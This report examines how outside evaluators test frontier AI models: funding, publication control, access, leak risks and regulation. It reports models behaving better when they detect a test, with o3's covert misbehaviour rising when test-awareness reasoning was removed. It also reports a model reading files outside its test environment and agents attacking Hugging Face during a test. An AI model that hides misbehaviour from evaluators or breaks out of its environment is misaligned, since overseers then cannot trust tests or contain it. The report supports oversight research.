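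### Who pays the evaluators

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Some of its income comes from AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. METR could therefore survive financially if a developer cut it off, but it would lose access and free tokens.

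Other evaluators have closer financial ties. Google pays outside evaluators for their time, which gives them a reason to want the next contract. The consultancy Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models, and the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic says evaluators should own no part of the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that standard, unless its evaluators work quite separately from the rest of the firm.

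Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use it to hire evaluators. Evaluators would no longer need to please a particular developer to get paid, but they would still need that developer's permission to test its models.

### Who can stop publication

Contracts differ a lot in how much evaluators can publish:

| Developer and evaluator | Who controls publication |
|---|---|
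| Google and unnamed evaluators, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's own experts rate the results and write the reports |
| xAI and unnamed evaluators, Grok-4 | Evaluators may publish after xAI's review |
| Z.ai and a Chinese government institute, GLM-4.6 | Evaluators may publish freely after release |
| OpenAI and METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post |
| Anthropic and SecureBio, October 2026 | Anthropic must approve publication |
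| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | METR decides, but Anthropic can remove a few kinds of secret |

METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its draft only for confidential information. It also says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An evaluator who knows a company's communications team will read the draft may also write more cautiously from the start, and the edits wouldn't show it.

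When developers summarise outside tests, they choose what to emphasise. Anthropic reports that an unnamed partner saw Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic rated this as low severity, and readers can't tell from the summary whether the partner agreed.

### Has an evaluator lost access after criticism?

The most suspicious case is Anthropic's decision not to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, and Anthropic had never before excluded AISI from pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. eWeek reports that the decision worried British officials.

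Pauses in testing are another plausible explanation. Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity tests after its models reached real systems, and it resumed them on 31 August with stricter rules for evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. AISI's own pause after its July incident lasted until about 1 October, weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. But OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so the institute could clearly do some useful work. The order of events isn't enough to show that Anthropic was punishing AISI.

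METR's experience suggests that testers can publish a developer's weaknesses without losing access. In March 2026 it published an account of several new vulnerabilities that one of its staff had found in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Seven months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access than it had given any other evaluator.

Developers have a reason to tolerate critics like METR, because praise from an evaluator who never criticises anyone is worth little. This incentive protects a well-known evaluator with few competitors better than a new group that developers could easily replace. The evidence supports the claim that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill, but it doesn't yet show that developers withdraw access from critics. If evaluators softened their reports to avoid losing access, there would be no public trace of it.

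### Apollo's case for looking inside the model

Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some behave better when they detect it. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI for deception, and the auditing institute AVERI argue in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators therefore need to look inside the model.

Apollo and OpenAI measured the effect of test awareness by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages about whether it was being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary tests could therefore seriously understate how often a model misbehaves if its reasoning raises the possibility that it is being tested.

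A model's chain of thought doesn't always reveal these suspicions. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken signs of test awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. A newer method, which translates activations into words, found signs 16% of the time even though the model never mentioned a test. These figures suggest that written reasoning misses a lot, but they are weaker evidence of how much, because nobody knows the true rate.

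When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in two models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Suppressing part of a network might cause misbehaviour by itself, so evaluators would need to check whether suppressing unrelated patterns of similar strength has the same effect. They can do this only with access to the models' activations.

Apollo asks for three changes:

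- Evaluators should at least get the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and activations.
- If a developer can suppress a model's test awareness, outside evaluators should be able to do so too.
- Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

Equal access is the most practical of these demands, because developers have already built the tools. But it could discourage developers from building better internal tests, which they would then have to share.

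The o3 experiment doesn't justify full white-box access, because the researchers only had to edit text, which a developer could allow without showing anyone the activations. The results on unspoken awareness make a stronger case for white-box access, although they come from a developer studying its own models. Charnock and colleagues found that white-box methods had worked well on models with public weights, but that no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed model.

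METR also argues for deeper access because a traditional test before release can't show whether a later model that appears to misbehave less than GPT-5.6 Sol is safer or has learned to hide its behaviour. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught it.

### Theft, leaks and how to prevent them

Developers have good reasons to limit access. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

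Even log-probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. A language model calculates its scores for the next token from an internal list of numbers. If that list has 8,000 numbers, the scores for 100,000 possible tokens can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. Someone who collects log-probabilities for enough prompts can work out the length of the list, which developers usually keep secret.

Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts to map such risks. They rated a risk as high if the access would be a main means of attack, and the attack would be much harder without it. The table shows the high ratings and some of the precautions they recommend:

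| What evaluators can use | Risks rated high | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round safeguards | Time limits and an agreed way to report flaws |
| Internals and weights, to read | Theft, accidental exposure | Secure computers that block copying, and records of each session |
| Internals and weights, to change | Tampering, jailbreaks, use in real attacks, access that continues after the test | Isolated fine-tuning, vetting, automatic expiry |
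| System settings | None | Security training and minimal permissions |
| Training data | Copying the developer's methods, accidental exposure | Access only for those who need it |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure storage and security training |
| Connected tools | Access that continues after the test | Automatic expiry |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that continues after the test | Hardware security keys and automatic expiry |

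The ratings are expert opinions about what could happen and don't measure how often it does. Google, a developer with secrets to protect, helped pay for the project, though that doesn't make the ratings wrong.

The theft rating for reading internals is weak evidence against giving Apollo activations, because Hurel and colleagues put activations and weights in the same category. The obvious way to steal a model is to copy its weights, and developers can supply activations through an interface while keeping the weights on their own servers. Evaluators might still learn something about the model's design. Apollo's request for fine-tuning seems riskier, because fine-tuning changes the model, and that type of access received more high risk ratings than any other.

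The RUSI report's list of precautions doesn't cover tampering, even though the risk of it is high when evaluators can change a model. A developer could give evaluators a separate copy of the model and delete it afterwards, so their changes would never reach customers.

Evaluators can take precautions against leaks too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk but also means fewer colleagues can check the work.

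### What laws and agreements require

Anthropic itself argued in 2024 that testing was "insufficient" while it relied on decisions by individual companies, in Anthropic's *Third-party testing*. Governments and developers have since tried several remedies:

| Remedy | What it requires | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Qualified outside evaluators with adequate access, information, time and resources, with two exemptions | Whether to sign, whom to choose and, at first, what is adequate |
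| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model that covers the role of outside evaluators | Whether to use outside evaluators at all |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Duties similar to California's | Whether to use outside evaluators at all |
| Agreements with government institutes | Whatever the two sides agree | Which models to submit, and when |
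| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Access close to an employee's, with no veto on publication | Whom to invite, and whether to continue |

The EU has the strongest rules. Its AI Act requires every developer of the most capable models to assess the risks those models pose, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026. Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must use outside evaluators unless they have shown that a model is as safe as an earlier one, or can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could become a loophole, because a developer that offers only a few days of access may find few evaluators willing to do the work.

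The code is also unclear about how deep the access must be. The Future of Life Institute reads its examples of adequate access, which include activations, as applying to outside evaluators. Apollo describes the same passage as covering in-house testers, and wants the EU to publish guidelines on what state-of-the-art access means. If the institute is right, evaluators already have a good argument for much of what Apollo wants. The code also limits how signatories store and analyse evaluators' prompts, which would remove one obstacle testers faced with Fable 5.

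The California and New York laws rely mostly on disclosure and give evaluators no right of access. A developer that lets nobody test a model has to disclose that, which may be embarrassing.

Government institutes sometimes get more access than private evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. But a developer can decline to take part, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. Governments have more power as customers. Apollo suggests that the United States could require evaluations of the frontier AI it buys for high-stakes uses, though this wouldn't affect a developer that doesn't sell to the government.

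### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

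Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can remove customer data, legally protected communications and details of model architecture from them. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the removed information.

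Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps its embedded team separate, so even its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

Six evaluators can examine only a small part of Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees according to its prospectus, as cited by the blog thezvi. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. But even a small team inside the company can choose what to examine, while an outside evaluator sees mainly what the developer decides to send.

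Embedded evaluators can also study a model long before its release. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which shows that a model can do harm before any customer uses it. For this reason, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wants outsiders to test models during training.

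UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement but hadn't presented a plan by mid-October. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed the White House agreement on independent evaluations. A competitor that refuses to admit evaluators could still avoid the cost and the embarrassing reports.

Anthropic compares the METR team embedded there to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't send them away after a critical report, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Some critics therefore want governments to do the auditing, but few officials have METR's skills. A regulator could instead appoint METR or a similar group and decide how long it stays at the company.
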